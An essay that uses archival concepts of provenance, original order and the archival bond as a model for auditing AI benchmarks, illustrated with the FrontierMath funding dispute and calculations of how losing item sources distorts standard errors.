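# Archival provenance as a model for auditing the origins of AI benchmarks

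## What archivists mean by provenance and why it matters for benchmarks

In archival work, the provenance of a body of records is the person or organisation that created it and the work they were doing at the time. The term also refers to the rule of keeping one creator's records together, separate from everyone else's, and interpreting each record in that context. European archives adopted this rule during the nineteenth century, and most archives still use it to arrange and describe their holdings.

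An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. The tasks may come from an examination board, a programming forum, or a few hundred people paid by the piece through a website. Anyone who relies on a benchmark score also relies on the source of its tasks, often without knowing much about it. Archivists have worked for nearly two centuries on how much a reader needs to know about a document's origin before treating it as evidence. The problem is similar, so their practice is a possible model for auditing benchmarks.

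### The archivist's terms

Suppose that in 1890 a ministry of public works receives a letter from a town asking for money for a bridge. A clerk stamps a number on the letter and starts a file. An engineer's report goes into the file, then a note from an official who thinks the bridge is too expensive, then a copy of the ministry's refusal.

The letter is a *record*, a document that someone made or received in the course of an activity and kept as evidence of it. The US federal definition, which the Society of American Archivists reproduces in its dictionary of archival terms, covers material "made or received" by an agency and excludes library and museum material kept only for reference or exhibition. By that definition, the town's letter is a record of the ministry, which received it, but a printed treatise on bridges in the ministry's library is not.

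The bridge file and the thousands of others like it make up the ministry's *fonds*, a term archivists borrowed from French. A fonds is the whole body of records that one creator produced in the course of its work, and the Society of American Archivists adds that it comes about through "an organic process". Organic here means that the records accumulated as a by-product of the ministry's business without anyone composing them as a whole, which is partly why archivists trust them. Schellenberg, who wrote *Archival Principles of Arrangement* (1961) while at the US National Archives, argued there that such papers often hold "an unconscious and therefore impartial record of the action". The official who complained about the cost of the bridge was trying to save money and wasn't thinking about historians.

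*Respect des fonds* is the rule that archivists must not mix the records of different creators. The letter stays with the ministry's papers, even if a historian of engineering would find a single collection on bridges more convenient. *Original order* is the arrangement that the creator gave the records, which archivists try to preserve. They can often recover it from signs of ordinary office habits. Dalhousie Libraries' *Original order*, a guide to one university's archives, lists file numbers, classification systems, file names and the date ranges on labels. If an archivist re-sorted the ministry's papers by sender, the town's request would end up in one box and the engineer's report in another, and a reader of the request would find nothing with it to explain why it failed.

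That re-sorting would damage the *archival bond*, the relations that link a record to the others produced by the same activity. The Italian archivist Giorgio Cencetti proposed the idea in 1939, according to the Society of American Archivists. In *Research Issues in Archival Bond*, Duranti and Guercio (1997) treat the bond as what turns a document into a record, so that several identical documents become different records once each has its place among others. The website of InterPARES Trust, an international research project on digital records, gives the example of two documents that both read "press the red button". One belongs to the paperwork for a lift repair and the other to the procedure for a nuclear launch. The files may be identical bit for bit, but they are evidence of different acts.

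Two more terms concern what happens to the records later. *Appraisal* is the archivist's decision about what to keep and what to discard. An archivist might keep the bridge files but discard forty years of ink receipts. The Society of American Archivists notes that the same word also has a separate meaning, estimating market price. *Custody* is the holding of records and responsibility for keeping them safe. *The Archival Paradigm*, published in 2000 by the US Council on Library and Information Resources (CLIR), describes how archivists protect records as evidence by showing an unbroken chain of custody, documenting exactly what they received from the creator, and logging every act of preservation. If the bridge file spent ten years in a retired official's attic, a careful archivist writes that down, because somebody could have removed the awkward note.

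### From the French circular to the Brussels congress

Duchein (1983), in *Theoretical Principles and Practical Problems of Respect des fonds in Archival Science*, recounts that until the early nineteenth century archivists sorted records by subject, place or whatever else seemed convenient, and saw no harm in breaking up papers that had arrived together. The practice did most damage where a single depository held the archives of many bodies. The French Revolution had brought royal, judicial and monastic archives into the new Archives nationales in Paris. Its first two directors, Armand Camus and Pierre Daunou, treated them as one collection with five divisions: legislative, administrative, domanial (titles to state property), judicial and historical. They took whatever struck them as interesting from the other four divisions and put it in the historical one. Duchein writes that in many cases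 this made it impossible to establish where a document had come from.

The remedy came in Circular No. 14 to the archives of the French *départements*, dated 24 April 1841. Natalis de Wailly, who headed the section responsible for those archives at the Ministry of the Interior, wrote it, and the minister signed it. In it, de Wailly told archivists to gather into one fonds all the documents that came from a given body, establishment, family or individual. He also warned, in a less often quoted passage, that documents that merely refer to an establishment do not belong in its fonds, so a letter about a hospital, sent to a prefect, belongs to the prefect's papers.

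Accounts differ on when the principle was first set out. Schellenberg and CLIR trace it to regulations that François Guizot issued in 1839 as minister of public instruction. Michetti (2017), in *Provenance in the Archives*, quotes the French text of the 1841 circular and gives its full citation, so 1841 is easier to defend.

The circular was also more modest than its later reputation suggests. The archivist Nancy Bartlett, drawing on the minutes of the commission that oversaw the departmental archivists, found that its members regarded the rule as a preliminary standard. Many provincial archivists were unsupervised beginners, and sorting by creator was simpler than classifying by subject and limited the harm they could do. The rule applied only to records from before 1789, and the Archives nationales, which answered to a different ministry, did not follow it. A few days later, in a passage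 Duchein quotes, de Wailly defended the rule largely on grounds of convenience, arguing that under any other system archivists risked not knowing where to find a document. The argument that the rule protects records as evidence owes more to later writers. This history is mildly encouraging for anyone thinking of borrowing the rule, because it was meant to be usable by people without much training.

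*Provenance*, by Tognoli and Guimarães, explains that under the French rule archivists still grouped papers by subject within each fonds. In 1881 the Prussian State Archives went further, with a regulation that the archivist Max Lehmann drafted. Under the *Provenienzprinzip*, or principle of provenance, archivists were to group records by the administrative unit that had created them, rather than only by institution, as the French did. Under the *Registraturprinzip*, they were to keep the order and designations that the agency had given the papers in the course of its business. This was possible because Prussian agencies had registry offices, whose staff logged and filed all incoming and outgoing papers, so the records already had an order to preserve.

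In 1898 three Dutch archivists, Muller, Feith and Fruin, combined the French and Prussian ideas in the *Manual for the Arrangement and Description of Archives*, usually called the Dutch Manual. They justified these ideas by arguing, in a passage that Michetti quotes, that an archive "is always the reflection of the functions of that body" or official whose activities created it. If so, rearranging the papers destroys information about how the body worked, even when every sheet survives. The manual spread abroad in translation, and in 1910 an international congress of archivists and librarians in Brussels adopted provenance as the profession's basic rule. Archivists have never agreed as firmly on the details, and they have disputed original order in particular since at least the 1930s.

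### Paintings, databases and archives

Outside archives, most people know the word provenance from art, where it means an object's chain of ownership from its creation to the present. Milosch (2017), in *Digital Provenance*, describes the subject of museum research this way. A curator wants to know who bought a painting from the artist, who inherited it, and whether anybody stole it. A good answer helps show that the painting is genuine and that the museum may keep it.

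Computer scientists borrowed the word, sometimes with explicit reference to art. *The Provenance of Electronic Data* (2008), for example, opens with the authority that an art object gains from a documented history. In computing, provenance means the chain of sources and processing steps behind a data object. It is also called *lineage*, which is less confusing here. If a database table holds the average rainfall for a district, its lineage would list the weather stations, the readings, the program that discarded faulty values, and that program's version. Software can record much of this automatically as the data is processed.

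Archivists start from a whole body of records and the activity behind it, whereas art historians and computer scientists usually follow one object through time. Niu (2013) compared the fields in *Provenance* and found that archivists usually describe the origin of an entire collection, occasionally that of a single record, and nothing smaller. Computer scientists will trace a single value, but they take less interest in the social and political setting in which it was produced. The International Council on Archives, whose definition Michetti cites, defines provenance as the relationships between records and the people or organisations that created, kept and used them, and between records and the functions that made them necessary.

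In practice the senses overlap. The Society of American Archivists gives two meanings for provenance, origin and the history of custody and ownership, and its entry includes a case where archivists confused them. Private collectors had donated photographs from the work of a man named Worcester to various institutions. The archivists thought they were following the principle of provenance when they filed the pictures under the donors' names, but this hid the fact that the pictures came from Worcester.

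An examination question shows what each approach would add to a benchmark's documentation. A complete lineage might show which file and web address the question came from, when someone downloaded it, and that a script then stripped out the formatting. Duchein's list of what a reader must know to appreciate a document is broader. It includes the process the document was part of, its purpose, its intended recipient, and how it reached its present holder. For the examination question, that means finding out who set the paper, which candidates it was for, what other questions appeared with it, and whether the examiners later withdrew it, all of which could be missing from a flawless processing log.

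### What a benchmark is made of

A benchmark consists of *items*. Each item pairs a task with a reference answer or, for a programming task, a test that a correct program passes. The reference answers and tests form the *answer key*. A *scorer* compares the system's output with the key by matching text, running code, or asking a person or another AI system to judge. Many benchmarks also divide their items into *splits*. Developers may study one split while they build and adjust a system, and they reserve the test split for the final measurement. The *compiler* is the person or team that assembled the benchmark. Instead of writing the items, the compiler may have taken them from existing sources or paid *annotators* to write, label or check them.

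A compiler might present 1,000 multiple-choice questions as a test of medical knowledge, and a system might match the answer key on 870 of them, scoring 87%. How well that score measures medical knowledge depends on where the questions and answers came from, and an unknown origin can make the score unreliable in at least three ways.

The answer key may contain mistakes. If 50 of the 1,000 reference answers are wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would score 95%, and a system that scored 97% must have reproduced some of the mistakes. A two-point gap between leading systems would then be weak evidence that one answers medical questions better. Knowing where each reference answer came from would make the mistakes easier to find, though someone would still have to correct them. If most of them came from one revision website, the compiler could recheck every item from that site.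 Without a record of sources, someone would have to recheck all 1,000.

Another risk is contamination, in which the questions or their answers may be in the system's training data. If the system has memorised 200 of 1,000 questions and would get 60% of the other 800 right, it scores 68%, eight points above its score on the questions it hasn't memorised. Whether the questions were on the public web before training depends on their origin and later custody.

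A benchmark can have correct answers and no leaked questions but still draw on unrepresentative sources. All 1,000 questions in a medical benchmark, for example, might come from one country's licensing examination, with that country's drug names, treatment guidelines and common diseases. The score would then measure readiness for that examination, and a hospital elsewhere that read it as a measure of general medical knowledge would be misled. Checking the questions one at a time will not expose this problem, because no single question is at fault. The problem is in the makeup of the whole set and the activity that produced it, and archivists are used to working at that level.

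Benchmark compilers tend to arrange questions by subject, roughly as Camus and Daunou arranged records in Paris. Pooling questions from a dozen sources and filing them under anatomy, pharmacology and surgery suits a reader who wants a score for each subject. But it hides the questions' origins just as thoroughly as the Paris arrangement did, unless the compiler has also recorded each question's source.

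The archival remedy may still not carry over, because it was designed for offices with filing systems and may not suit data that no office produced. Schellenberg thought that perhaps the only records without an organic character were artificial collections, which collectors or archivists put together themselves, and a benchmark looks much like one. Duchein wanted any body that creates a fonds to have a name and a legal existence, defined powers, a known place in a hierarchy and a head who can take decisions. The ministry with its bridge file easily meets these requirements. Several thousand strangers who posted questions on a forum do not, and neither do annotators who each worked for twenty minutes and never learned what the work was for. The compiler's own instructions, drafts and messages are ordinary records, if somebody kept them, but the items themselves may have been created and used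 elsewhere long before the compiler found them.

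## Who counts as the creator of a benchmark

Before archivists describe a body of records, or fonds, they write an account of whoever created it. Duchein thought no other work on a fonds could be valid without this step. He wanted every finding aid, the guide to what a fonds contains, to open with the creating agency's history, its powers and how those powers had changed. Cook, in *The Concept of the Archival Fonds in the Post-Custodial Era* (1993), argued that archivists cannot even identify a fonds without understanding "the nature, scope and authority of the creator".

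For the ministry with the bridge file, the entry would give the ministry's official name (its identity) and the law that put it in charge of roads and bridges (its mandate). The history would cover the ministry's founding, reorganisations and abolition. Under function, the archivist would describe what the staff did, such as surveying sites and paying contractors, which might differ from what the law intended. The entry would also describe the ministry's relations with other bodies. If the ministry needed the treasury's approval for any large grant, a reader would interpret its refusal of the town's bridge differently.

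### Duchein's five tests

To keep a fonds whole, archivists have to know where it ends, which is hard in a large organisation. A ministry contains directorates, which contain offices, and all of them produce records. Duchein described two extreme positions. Maximalists treat everything under one ministry as a single fonds, and the socialist states of Eastern Europe went as far as declaring one fonds for the whole state. Minimalists give each of the smallest working units its own fonds. Duchein thought this risked making the idea meaningless, because the records of neighbouring offices depend on one another as much as the offices do.

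Duchein also criticized the earlier compromises. The English archivist Hilary Jenkinson had looked for an administration that could handle all its business without outside authority, and Duchein objected that no such administration exists. In 1940–41, a committee at the US National Archives settled for groups of a size convenient for listing, drawn up "in a somewhat arbitrary fashion". Duchein faulted the Americans only for openly admitting a looseness that other countries hid.

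His own answer was a set of five conditions for any agency, public or private, that creates a fonds:

1. It has its own name and a legal existence, which a dated act such as a law or decree established.
2. It has precise and stable powers, and a text with legal or regulatory force defines them.
3. The founding act fixes its place in the administrative hierarchy and makes clear which higher body it answers to.
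4. It has a responsible head who can decide at least some matters without referring them upwards.
5. As far as possible, an organisation chart sets out its internal structure.

By these tests, a subordinate agency with its own legal existence creates a fonds, and so does a local branch, but an internal division of a ministry doesn't. The fonds therefore form a hierarchy that mirrors the hierarchy of agencies.

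Duchein conceded that nobody may know when a very old agency was founded, and that modern agencies gain, lose and exchange powers. An agency that takes over another's work usually takes some of its files too. Horsman notes in *The Last Dance of the Phoenix* (2002) that such changes often blur the boundaries of the fonds, and Cook adds that several bodies may create the same records at the same time.

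Duchein's rule for records that change hands is useful for benchmarks. If a fonds passes through other agencies but keeps its identity, its provenance is still the agency that created it. But if another agency absorbs the papers so thoroughly that they lose their identity, archivists should treat that agency as the papers' provenance.

### Seven roles behind a benchmark

Making a medical benchmark might involve seven parties. An examination board writes the questions, and a revision website publishes them. A compiler copies them from the website and pays annotators to check the answers. A foundation funds the work, a university owns the result, and a hosting service distributes the files.

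The table shows the results of applying Duchein's tests to each role. A company's articles of association count as a founding act here, which is a generous reading of the tests. Two roles have two rows each because an institution and a loose group of individuals get very different results.

| Role | Name and legal existence | Defined powers | Place in a hierarchy | Responsible head | Known structure |
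|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author: examination board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Author: forum user | Username only | No | No | No | No |
| Platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Annotator | Often an account number only | No | No | No | No |
| Compiler: institute or company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Compiler: informal research team | Name only | No | No | Sometimes | Partly |
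| Funder: company or foundation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Owner: company or university | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Host | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Forum users and annotators, who may have written every question, fail Duchein's tests partly because he designed them for agencies. Under de Wailly's earlier circular, an individual could have a fonds too, so a forum user's own papers would qualify if someone had kept them. The platform, the funder and the host pass nearly every test without having written anything. The tests can show that a body is capable of having a fonds, but not that a particular benchmark belongs in it. A hosting service's fonds would include its own contracts and correspondence, but storing someone else's medical questions on its servers doesn't make them part of that fonds.

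Asking whose activity produced a benchmark helps connect it with one of these bodies. Cook gives the example of a famous author whose papers are in three university archives, and argues that they are one fonds because one person created them. Archivists should still record who owned and transferred the papers, as long as this doesn't obscure who created them. By that reasoning, a benchmark's owner and host belong in its history but don't count as its creators unless they also helped make it.

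That leaves the authors and the compiler, and Duchein's rule about absorbed papers helps to choose between them. If a compiler takes over an examination board's papers intact, the board remains the creator. If the compiler pools questions from a dozen sources and nobody can separate them any more, the compiler becomes the creator of the whole. Naming the compiler as creator and listing the other parties under relations is probably right for most benchmarks. Awkwardly, this lets a compiler become the creator by losing track of who wrote the questions. It also fails for an informal team that came together for one paper and then dispersed. Some archivists, notably Peter Scott in Australia, responded to similar problems by giving up the rule that each body of records has a single creator.

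### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished mathematics problems, many of which could take a specialist hours or days. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch has a name, a director and a stated mission, so a reader could easily have recorded it as the creator without looking further.

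On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch posted a fifth version of its paper on the benchmark, with a new line thanking OpenAI for "their support in creating the benchmark". Epoch hadn't acknowledged any support from the company in the first four versions.

In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained about this on the forum LessWrong, in a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or work on them in shared online editors. The contractor believed that most of them expected Epoch to keep the questions and answers to itself. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply, and Fortune (2025) reported the apology on 21 January.

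Epoch AI disclosed the terms of the deal that month in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a nearly finished set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 launch.

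A creator entry at release would have had to cover these facts:

| Part of the entry | Fact to state in November 2024 | When Epoch made it public |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Epoch compiled the benchmark from problems by more than 60 mathematicians | At release |
| Mandate | OpenAI commissioned and paid for the problems | December 2024, as "support"; January 2025, as a commission |
| History | The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot | January 2025 |
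| Function | Whether OpenAI could train models on the problems, as well as test them | January 2025 (a verbal agreement not to train) |
| Relations | OpenAI owned the problems, had access to them and controlled who else could see them | January 2025 |

The last row corresponds to Duchein's third test, which requires an agency's subordination to a higher body to be clear. The fit is inexact because Epoch was OpenAI's contractor and kept the right to publish unwelcome scores. But OpenAI had the final say on sharing and disclosure, and nobody reading the November paper could have known that.

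An entry of this kind might have broken the contract. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing who the funder was or that the funder had access to the data. Epoch later added that the agreement did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The two accounts are compatible if the contract protected only OpenAI's identity. Archivists handle a similar restriction by listing a closed file as closed without revealing its contents. Epoch could at least have told every mathematician that an unnamed AI company was paying, but it is less clear whether it could have told the public.

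Epoch's staff also gave inconsistent accounts of the held-out problems, which were meant as an independent check. Besiroglu's reply referred to a set that OpenAI had not seen. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that the set was still in development. Epoch then disclosed in its formal statement that OpenAI would see the problems but not the solutions. A dated entry would have given readers a single account to hold Epoch to.

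Epoch has since changed its practice. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), director Jaime Sevilla acknowledged that OpenAI's sole access "has diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". He promised that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer AI companies access on equal terms, and name the funders at release. A newer benchmark of unsolved problems follows the first two promises. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch alone owns this benchmark and that anyone can buy the programs that check solutions. When the benchmark launched in July 2026, only OpenAI had bought access.

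The notices on the original benchmark still vary in how much they disclose. The project page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, credits OpenAI's support without specifying what it was. The results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, is more useful because it states that OpenAI provided funding and has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Our World in Data (2026) repeats the funding notice beside its own chart of the scores, where people who never visit Epoch's site can see it.

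Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) comes closer to crediting everyone involved. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed the problems. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that he considered significant and difficult. A Google project had already translated 50 of them into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and an AI system translated the other 18 at Epoch's direction. These credits give readers a starting point for tracing an error in a translation.

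### Whether the creator matters if the items are correct

A sceptic could reply that a mathematics problem has the same answer whoever paid for it. If every question is clear and every reference answer is right, a score of 25% means the system solved a quarter of the problems, so an auditor would do better to check the questions and answers than to investigate the funder.

FrontierMath's history partly supports this objection. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. An audit the following year found errors in 42%. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version with 135 corrected problems and 12 fewer problems. An AI-assisted review of the problems uncovered the errors, and no amount of detail about OpenAI's contract would have exposed them.

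But a score also depends on what the developer did before the test, which can't be learned by checking that the items are correct. Suppose a developer has 20 equally good versions of a model, each with a 25% chance of solving any one of 290 problems. If it tests them all and announces only the best result, that result will average close to 30% through luck alone. Doing this wouldn't break a promise not to train on the problems. Several people replying to the LessWrong post worried that a company with its own copy of the benchmark could use it in a similar way, testing many small models and keeping whichever design does best. That would be much harder if the company had to send each model to Epoch for testing. There is no evidence that OpenAI inflated o3's score this way. Glazer believed the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

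Incentives also matter. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argued that a technology company can profit from a misleading result even if the truth comes out later, as long as it has an unbeatable lead by then. He also thought the held-out set was nearly worthless, since a company that has the problems can pay mathematicians to solve them. He predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3.

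That prediction looks too pessimistic. Epoch later tested OpenAI's models itself and got different results from OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests innocent explanations. OpenAI may have used more computing power or better supporting software, and it had tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. Even so, anyone comparing the two scores needs to know which organisation ran which test.

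By 2026 Epoch AI was publishing enough about access to FrontierMath for readers to check whether it affected scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the benchmark's three lower tiers, along with solutions to 237. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. That gap is not statistically significant. But the smaller group has only 53 problems, which makes the margin of error on the difference roughly 15 percentage points either way, so a real ten-point advantage could easily go undetected.

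The hardest tier offers a cleaner comparison because OpenAI had neither the held-out problems nor their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of those problems, compared with 25% of the ones OpenAI could see. This difference wasn't significant either, and it is based on only 48 problems. When Epoch released the corrected benchmark, the top scores went to Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, which didn't have OpenAI's access. It solved 87% of the problems in the lower tiers and 88% in the hardest, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

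None of this suggests that OpenAI gained much from its access. But readers can check this only because Epoch now publishes how many problems and solutions OpenAI has and reports separate scores for the rest. In December 2024, someone comparing o3's 25.2% with the previous best of 2% could not have known that OpenAI, which made o3, also owned the test.

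## Keeping items linked to their sources and to each other

A description of a benchmark's creator applies to the benchmark as a whole. It may name the examination board that set the questions, but it won't show which questions came from the same paper or which ones candidates had to read together. Archivists preserve such connections by keeping records in their original order and protecting the archival bond between them.

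### Evidence in the arrangement

In the ministry's bridge file, the official's complaint about the cost comes after the engineer's report and before the refusal. From this order, a reader can infer that the official had probably seen the engineer's figures and that the complaint probably contributed to the refusal, even if none of the documents records either fact.

MacNeil (2008), in *Archivalterity*, explains that archivists keep records in their original order to protect the records' links to each other, to the actions they were part of, and to their creator. One of MacNeil's examples is the archive of the Bakunins, a Russian noble family. Archivists in St Petersburg sorted the papers by author into 661 units, an arrangement that would separate a letter from its reply. But the pages still bear two or three older sets of numbers, and needle holes from earlier arrangements run along the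 folds, so a historian could recover some of the former order. When a compiler pastes a benchmark question into a spreadsheet, the question carries no such physical traces of its earlier arrangement.

Archivists have disagreed about where to look for original order. Muller, of the Dutch Manual, looked to the structure of the administration, while Lehmann relied on the registry's filing scheme. Cencetti found it in the archival bond, which he called "originary, necessary and determined". Duranti explained these terms in *The Archival Bond* (1997), in a passage quoted by InterPARES Trust. The bond is originary because it begins when somebody sets a document aside among the records of an activity. It is necessary because every record has one, and determined because its character depends on the function of the group. Cencetti's version suits benchmarks best, because the questions on an exam paper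 can share this bond even if no registry filed them.

The bond also restricts what archivists may remove. According to Duranti and Guercio, archivists have always considered it unacceptable to select records one at a time, because this destroys the bond, whereas selecting whole groups leaves it intact. A benchmark compiler who takes seven good questions from a twenty-question exam paper breaks this rule. Few compilers could work any other way, so the practical remedy is to record the relations that the selection cuts.

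Digital records need this written account anyway. Duranti observed in a later encyclopaedia entry, which InterPARES Trust also quotes, that on paper the bond is implicit in a record's place in the file. In a digital system, someone has to state the bond in the metadata, the descriptive information stored with the record. The Society of American Archivists quotes a related warning about the photo-sharing site Flickr, where people can go straight to a single picture and may lose the context of its creation and use.

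### What to record for each item

Suppose question 14 on a medical licensing paper asks which drug the doctor should prescribe next. The patient's history appears above question 13, and question 14 makes no sense without it. If a compiler copies question 14 alone, nobody can answer the resulting item properly, though some systems will guess correctly. A short set of entries would let a reader discover the problem:

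| What to record | Entry for question 14 | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source identifier | National licensing examination, June 2019, paper 2 | Find the other items from that paper |
| Position in the source | Question 14 of 20 | Look up the original and check the copy |
| Accompanying items | Shares a patient history with questions 13 and 15; the benchmark omits both | See that the item lacks context |
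| Answer key | Option C, from the board's corrected key | Check which answer the compiler used |
| Scorer | Exact match on the option letter, version 1.2 | Repeat the marking |

A question's position may need two entries if the compiler took it from a revision website, because it had one place in the exam and another on the site. Older archivists would have wanted only the place in the exam. Jenkinson complained that earlier custodians had rearranged the State Papers four times between about 1620 and 1862. MacNeil argues that such rearrangements are part of the records' history, and proposes the term "custodial bond" for the relations between records and the people who have looked after them. Recording both positions for a benchmark takes almost no effort, and the website's arrangement might explain why two questions have swapped answers.

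The last two rows of the table follow advice that Duranti and Guercio gave for electronic records. The parts of an electronic record may be stored in different places in a computer system, so archivists must identify each part and link them permanently. They proposed a "record profile", an annotation that stays attached to the record for as long as the record exists. Benchmark items have the same problem, because the question, answer key and scorer are often in separate files. If a compiler shuffles the four options but leaves the key at C, the key now points to a different drug. If the key is "5 mg" and the scorer requires an exact match, it marks "5 milligrams" wrong. Changing the scorer can change the results even when the questions and answers stay the same, as happened with DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark.

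*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) comes close to this standard. The benchmark tests whether AI systems that grade other systems' work give the same verdict when the instructions are reworded. Each of its 880 items, drawn from four existing datasets, is labelled with its dataset, split, original record identifier and source configuration. The loading program stops if it can't reach a source, and it cannot generate substitute items. The team had reason to be careful, because they had withdrawn an earlier version after describing its 75 items as coming from existing benchmarks when the items were stored in the program's own code.

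Good source identifiers were not enough to reveal every fault in the rebuilt benchmark. In one task, the system chooses the better of two responses, and some responses were reused in several pairs with contradictory answers. A system that judged correctly and consistently would have lost marks on nearly half the items. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that this fault was invisible in the labels and the provenance data, and appeared only when they compared items that shared a response. They removed 67 pairs because of it. An audit therefore needs links between items as well as a link from each item to its source.

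### The statistical cost of losing the source

Missing source identifiers also make a score look more precise than it is. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 20 from each of 50 exam papers, and a system answers 80% correctly. The standard error measures how far the score would typically move if the compiler had drawn a different set of similar questions. If the questions were independent, it would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points.

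Questions from the same paper usually aren't independent. The same examiners set them, perhaps with the same textbook in mind, so a system that gets one right is somewhat more likely to get the others right. The intra-cluster correlation, written ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if results on questions from the same paper are no more alike than results on questions from different papers, and 1 if the system gets every paper either completely right or completely wrong.

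The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the consequences, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to model evaluation:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of questions per paper. Each question shares its paper with 19 others, and each of those adds ρ times the variance that the question would contribute alone. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Dividing 1,000 by 2.9 gives an effective sample of about 345 independent questions. The standard error rises by a factor of √2.9, from about 1.3 points to 2.2.

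| Correlation within a paper | Design effect | Effective sample | Standard error at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 345 | 2.2 points |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 149 | 3.3 points |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 5.7 points |

At a correlation of 0.1, the 95% range around the score widens from 77.5–82.5% to about 75.8–84.2%. If a rival system scored 84%, its lead would be significant in a simple comparison of the two scores under the first calculation but not under the second. Comparing the systems question by question is more sensitive, but it also needs a correction for grouping.

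The system's score is 80% in every row. Only the uncertainty changes, and an analyst can't calculate it without knowing which exam paper each question came from. MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, doesn't identify each item's source, so nobody can group its questions by exam paper to make this correction.

The analyst also needs to know how the compiler chose the questions. *GYROval* cites work by the economist Alberto Abadie and others showing that the need for a correction depends on how the sample was drawn, not on correlation alone. A compiler who drew one question from each of 1,000 papers would have no groups to correct for. The same source puts the usual minimum at about 50 groups, which the 50 exam papers only just meet. With fewer groups, the corrected standard errors tend to be too small.

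Benchmarks vary widely in how much the grouping matters. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without allowing for related questions. Clustered standard errors, which allow for them, add up how far the results in each group deviate from the average together, so the analyst doesn't have to assume the same correlation for every group.

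| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Standard error, ignoring groups | Standard error, allowing for groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 text passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 mathematics problems, each in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 text passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

DROP has about 16 questions per passage, while RACE-H has only three or four, which probably explains much of the difference between them.

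*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with even heavier grouping. It tests knowledge of industrial maintenance, and 5,180 of its questions come from just 118 rules that engineers wrote. The team estimated the correlation within a rule at 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample of roughly 130. That estimate looks too pessimistic, because the margins of error they calculated directly from the results for each rule were only 3.2 times as wide as the uncorrected ones, which corresponds to about 500 independent questions. The top two models were hard to separate even before the correction, with a p-value of 0.15, meaning that equally good models would show a gap at least that large 15% of the time. With the rule as the unit of analysis, the p-value rose to 0.51.

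In JudgeSense, by contrast, the correction made little difference. An early analysis script inferred the groups from the items' names and counted 250 sources for one task and 130 for another, instead of 125 and 68. The correct identifiers were in a field of the data that the script didn't read. When Bellibatlu and colleagues used them, no margin of error in the study widened by more than 0.002, and no conclusion changed. Because they had kept the identifiers, they could check this without running new tests.

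Without source identifiers, analysts have to group the questions some other way, and their choice affects the results. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) tests whether MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has enough questions to separate each of its ten highest-ranked models from the next. Treating the questions as independent leaves four of the nine adjacent pairs unresolved. Grouping them by the benchmark's 14 subjects leaves six unresolved, finer subject groups leave five, and grouping by difficulty leaves all nine. Separating the fourth- and fifth-ranked models would take 432 questions if the questions are treated as independent, but 13,621 if they are grouped by subject, which is more than the benchmark contains.

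Software can also infer groups from the wording of the questions. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, did this for four sets of prompts designed to make models misbehave. They found that standard methods could overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Groups labelled by people mostly gave similar results. Inferring groups this way is a reasonable fallback, but similar wording is a poor guide to whether questions share an origin. An anatomy question and a pharmacology question by the same examiner may look unrelated, while examiners in two countries may ask almost the same thing about aspirin.

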